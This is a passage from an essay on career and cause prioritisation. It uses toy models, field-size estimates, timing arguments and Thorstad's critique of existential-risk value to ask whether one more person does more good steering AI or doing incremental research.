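| Risk reduction by the whole field | 8.5 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Risk reduction by the next person | 2 in a million | 20 in a million |

The large field has achieved about twenty times as much as the small one, but the next person does ten times as much good by joining the small one.

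This advantage shrinks as people move. Once about 400 of the 5,000 had switched, another person would add the same amount to either field. The large problem would still have ten times as many people, because its k is ten times as large. So the example supports some people switching, but not most of them.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explains why returns might be roughly logarithmic when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a solution is equally likely to need 10 to 100 years of work, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Going from 10 years of work to 100 takes 90 more years and raises the chance of success by a third. The next third takes another 900 years, and the last takes another 9,000. People who know more than this about a problem's difficulty should use that knowledge instead. The logarithmic rule is also unreliable for tiny fields, since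 it implies that a second person joining a lone researcher achieves as much as 5,000 people joining a field of 5,000.

### The size of the AI safety field

A September 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives similar figures, with a few dozen people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) remarked that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

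These figures probably leave many people out. An academic objected that the count of organisations missed safety researchers in universities and companies that don't use the label.

If k were 0.01 for AI safety, the next person would have reduced the risk by 25 in a million in 2022 and by 9 in a million in 2025. The field's growth alone would have cut the value of joining by almost two-thirds. But k may have risen over the same period, because more capable AI raises the stakes and gives researchers better systems to study.

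### Thresholds, bottlenecks and personal fit

Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. If the small problem needs a team of 100, the 51st person adds nothing unless another 49 follow. Usually nobody knows how many people are needed. Suppose each of the next thousand people is equally likely to be the one who completes the team, and completing it would cut the risk by half a percentage point. The next person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing it, so they reduce the risk by an average of 5 in a million. That is still more than they would achieve by joining the large field, but only a quarter of the 20 in a million that the smooth formula gives.

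A field can also have too many people in one role and too few in another. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of work. One AI policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run it drew only a few qualified applicants. If a good manager lets an organisation employ five researchers who would otherwise leave the field, she may add five times as much as a sixth researcher would, but she adds much less if those five would have found other jobs in AI safety.

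The same reasoning can favour recruiting. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has seven staff and has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work on AI safety full-time. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10 percentage points more likely to work in the field, BlueDot has added about 14 careers per staff member. The 10 points are an assumption, and 80,000 Hours has some interest in the answer because it does this kind of recruiting too. Those former students would make up almost the whole field on the 2025 counts, so either the field has grown quickly since then or people are using different definitions of an AI safety job.

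Personal fit can reverse the ranking of these two problems, as it did for the virologist choosing between AI and pandemics. If the chemist is 12 times as effective as the average recruit on the large problem but average on the small one, she reduces the risk by 24 in a million by joining the large field and by 20 in a million by joining the small one. Differences this big are plausible in skilled work. 80,000 Hours says AI safety employers often see a large gap between their best candidate and the next one, even when hundreds apply. Such a gap also makes the best candidate harder to replace.

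### When the work happens

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on a method for making AI safe may find that the danger came from a different kind of system, or that ordinary AI researchers would have developed the method anyway. This is a reason to leave specific research until later.

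Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner someone notices the better. Training and good organisation help for longer if they come early, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, so hiring more staff at the end can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

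He recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on choosing priorities, building skills and recruiting, and leave most specific research for later decades. He thought specific research done immediately might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research later, while early recruiting or a better choice of direction might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. He made an exception for early research that helps people choose priorities or makes the field respectable.

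Ord's advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The decade he set aside for preparation has passed. In March 2026 he put his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years away. Nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait if transformative AI may arrive in three years.

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper added the effect of crowding. Only people working now can help if AI comes soon, whereas many more people will have time to help if it comes late. He defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, and compared the direct value of a little extra work aimed at each:

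value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability that AI first arrives in that period, n is how well people can aim their work at it today, and r is the total effort the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and their median answers give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work aimed at early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as work aimed at later AI, even though the colleagues thought early AI was much less likely.

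He then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If each field grows exponentially, someone who makes a field 1 per cent bigger today leaves it 1 per cent bigger at every later date. A 1 per cent increase takes less work in the field that has received less so far. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work aimed at later AI was worth about one and a half times as much as work aimed at early AI.

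Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that the two kinds of work had similar value, with a weak case for doing more on early AI. The estimates varied enough to change this conclusion. His colleagues put the ratio of total effort anywhere from 1.4 to 30, which moves the first model's result from about 0.5 to 10.

The "soon" period in his paper ends in 2035. Someone who now considers the two periods equally likely would get a ratio of 15 from the first model and 3 from the second if nothing else had changed. But far more people now work on AI that may arrive soon, so the true ratios are probably lower.

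In January 2026, Forethought also considered how good the future would be if people prevented AI from taking over. MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimated the chance that humanity would then avoid several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power or people locking in bad values. They made estimates for three dates when AI might fully automate AI research.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
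|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both gave the highest value to 2035. They thought a small group was more likely to seize power if AI came very early, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence if it came late.

Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1.5 units if AI comes in 2027, but by only 1 unit if it comes in 2035. By Taylor's figures, she does more good in the 2027 case (1.5 × 0.21 = 0.32, against 0.27). By MacAskill's figures, the two cases are almost equal (0.066 against 0.068). She should then weight each case by how likely she thinks it is.

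MacAskill and Taylor concluded that people who already know the field and can start at once probably have the most influence over whether a takeover happens if AI comes early. Funders probably have more if it comes around 2035, because they need time to spend large sums well. People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively plan for later dates, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor warned that they might easily have reached different numbers on another day. I think the distinction between funders and workers is more reliable than the figures in the table.

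Timing can also decide an ordinary career question. Suppose the chemist could spend 2027 and 2028 on a policy degree that would make her 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036, but no more effective after that. She thinks 20 per cent of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029, 50 per cent between 2029 and 2036, and 30 per cent later. If we multiply each share by her effectiveness in that period, she scores 20 + 50 + 30 = 100 without the degree and 0 + 70 + 30 = 100 with it. But if her influence is three times as great before 2029 and a third as great after 2036, she scores 120 without the degree and 80 with it, so she should start work now.

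### Small probabilities and a vast future

A reduction of 2 in a million sounds too small to justify a career. The argument for steering depends on multiplying it by the value of humanity's whole future, and many people distrust arguments that rely on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous value.

Part of this worry disappears once we consider everyone working on the problem. In the example, 5,000 people together cut the risk by 8.5 percentage points, which is not negligible. Each person has a small share in that reduction, as a voter does in the result of an election. The worry is much more serious when success would be extremely unlikely even if everyone helped, as with the outcomes Tarsney thought one might give a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

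In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that a high level of existential risk can make reducing that risk less valuable than people assume. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count and that we should maximise expected value.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future's expected value is only four times the value of one century, because humanity probably won't last long.

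Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. They raise the chance of surviving the century by f × r. A future that has got through this century is worth v/r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of life as it is now, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also makes the people saved more likely to die out later, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

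Thorstad finds that more optimistic assumptions help less than one might expect. If the risk started at 20 per cent a century and people could cut it by a tenth in every future century, they would gain about 0.6 of a century. If value grew with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth less than five centuries.

These results are much smaller than Bostrom's astronomical numbers, but they aren't small. In Thorstad's simplest model with a 20 per cent risk, reducing this century's risk by 2 in a million is worth 0.00001 of a century. For eight billion people, that comes to about eight million years of life. If the chemist's new drug reaches 2,000 extra patients and gives each of them ten years, it adds 20,000 years of life.

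So the result depends heavily on k, which I invented. If one person removes 2 in a billion, the gain falls to 8,000 years of life and the drug is better. At the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in Tarsney's example, the gain is about one month of one person's life. Without a vast future, the case for steering depends on how much one person can change.

### Whether the danger is temporary

Thorstad thinks the best way to restore the astronomical value is to suppose that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Preventing extinction now would then preserve a very long future. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent a century during the time of perils.

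| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The future is worth a great deal only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should try hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

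He doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will make humanity that safe that soon. But in a footnote he sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many other questions for one paper. Many people who want to steer AI rely on this argument most.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, expected the risk to approach zero within a few centuries because people might detect and block every dangerous pathogen, settle other planets, and use AI to enforce treaties for billions of years. The commenter put the chance of reaching such a low level of risk above 50 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance would matter a great deal, since a tenth of 160 centuries is 16 centuries.

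Another commenter pointed out that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose we think humanity is equally likely to face a constant risk of 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent a century. If people are still alive after ten centuries, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the lower risk is the true one. We should therefore expect survivors to face less risk than our average estimate today.

This supports expecting a long future, but it doesn't by itself make work on risk more valuable. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v in both the dangerous world and the safe one, so its average value is also f × v. A third commenter warned against double counting by taking the large risk from one possible world and the long future from another. The value can be astronomical only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

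*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) started a discussion that also covered the size of future populations. Thorstad argues that birth rates fall as countries get richer, so the future may contain far fewer people than its resources could support. Ryan Greenblatt replied that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them. He also expected natural selection to raise birth rates eventually.

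In the same discussion, Trammell replied to another paper, in which Thorstad argues that long-term effects decide what is best in relatively few situations. Trammell said he wasn't defending longtermism itself, only pointing out that Greaves and MacAskill had already answered that paper with the example of asteroid monitoring. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact fairly well, so a donor can help prevent one without relying on guesses about AI. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such a gift does more than twice as much good in the long run as the best global health charity does in the short run. Other commenters replied that Thorstad already treats asteroids as a special case, and that longtermists mostly give priority to other problems, where prediction is much harder. I agree with them as far as steering AI is concerned. The asteroid example may show that a small probability can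 justify action, but we can't use it to estimate how much one more person changes the risk from AI.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* suggests that humanity might create immense value quickly with advanced technology, even if it later dies out. The post also relies partly on fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize should outweigh everything else. People who accept fanaticism have little reason to worry about Thorstad's models, since some small chance of a vast future always remains. Thorstad accepts that a modest chance of a short time of perils can produce astronomical values. He aims to lower the estimate by orders of magnitude through a series of separate doubts, and if a person's leverage is already tiny, the value of their contribution may not stay large after many such reductions.

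### When small steps add up

A more practical objection to putting direction first is that steering a technology also takes many incremental contributions. A licensing rule for drug-design models needs a test for poisons, a definition of a qualified laboratory, inspectors, and someone to answer companies' questions. Hardly anyone changes a technology's direction alone, so someone who leaves incremental research for steering may still make small additions, but to a different body of work.

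I think this is right, and it makes steering somewhat less glamorous. But the chemist still has to decide what she wants her small contributions to achieve together, and whether they will achieve anything.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is pessimistic about the second part. He thinks most unsolved fields have a hard central problem, and that a small result is useful only if it still works with whatever eventually solves that problem. Suppose a town wants a bridge, but nobody has found ground firm enough to hold one. Paving a road to one likely site is wasted effort if the bridge is built elsewhere, while opening a quarry helps wherever it is built.

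A critic replied that many fields advance mainly through small improvements that combine easily. In AI, one team can improve the training data while others improve the network's design or the chips it runs on. Ten independent improvements of 10 per cent make a system about 2.6 times as good (1.1¹⁰). The critic gave medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess as further examples.

Wentworth answered that small steps add up in those fields because somebody has already solved the central problem. The critic pointed out that many AI researchers didn't notice when their own field's central problem was solved, so a person may reasonably build on a method before anyone knows whether it is good enough. They also disagreed about whether today's safety methods could work for much more capable AI. Wentworth expected a change of approach to make most of them useless, while the critic thought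 careful use of them might lower the danger considerably.

A mechanical engineer who had moved to AI governance gave an example that supports both views. When a team designs a new surgical robot, the hardest part is often deciding which tools it must hold and how far it must move. If those requirements are wrong, even the best gearbox won't help. But over many years, robotics as a whole has advanced through many improvements to gearboxes, motors and processors, and different parts have limited progress at different times.

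Wentworth's argument gives the chemist a reason to prefer work that would be useful under several possible rules. A reliable test for poisons would help a licensing agency, a company that sets its own limits, or countries that want to check a treaty. Detailed comments on one clause of a bill are useless if the bill fails, but they could be more useful than the test if the bill is about to pass and the clause is wrong.

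### A mixed portfolio

If returns diminish and nobody knows when AI will arrive, a community should spread its people across several problems and several possible arrival dates. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI, because a single plan for both may suit neither. Some people should also continue working in medicine and other research. People will want treatments for disease whether AI arrives early or late, and an excellent biologist may be a poor policy analyst.

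People disagree about how to divide effort between preparing for early AI and preparing for late AI. A commenter on Ord's essay about when AI will arrive argued that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less often useful if AI comes early. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk are neglecting projects that take five years or more, though he thinks governments and universities do too little about early AI. He regrets once deciding that there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees only a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time.

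Each person need not divide their week in the same proportions. In the example with two problems, the next person does 20 units of good in the small field and 2 in the large one. If she joins the small field, the person after her does 19.6 there. Her effort barely reduces the small field's advantage, so she should spend all her time on it. If she splits her time equally, she does about 11 units of good. In practice she would probably do less, since people tend to get better at a job when they concentrate on it.

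Delaney makes a similar point about dates in *What timelines to act on*. He thinks people at leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives very soon, and high-school students on the possibility that it arrives later, even if they all agree on how likely each is. A student can't do much about a decision made next year, and an official may have left office by 2040.

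Specialising works well only if people consider what others are doing. If all 5,000 people in the large field made the same calculation and moved at once, the small field would have 5,050 people, and the next person would add only 0.2 in a million. Anyone deciding whether to switch should therefore ask how many others are about to switch, and people with unusual skills for the small problem should move first.

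By contrast, a large funder with enough money to employ 1,000 people would use up the small problem's advantage after hiring about 400, and should then start paying for other work.
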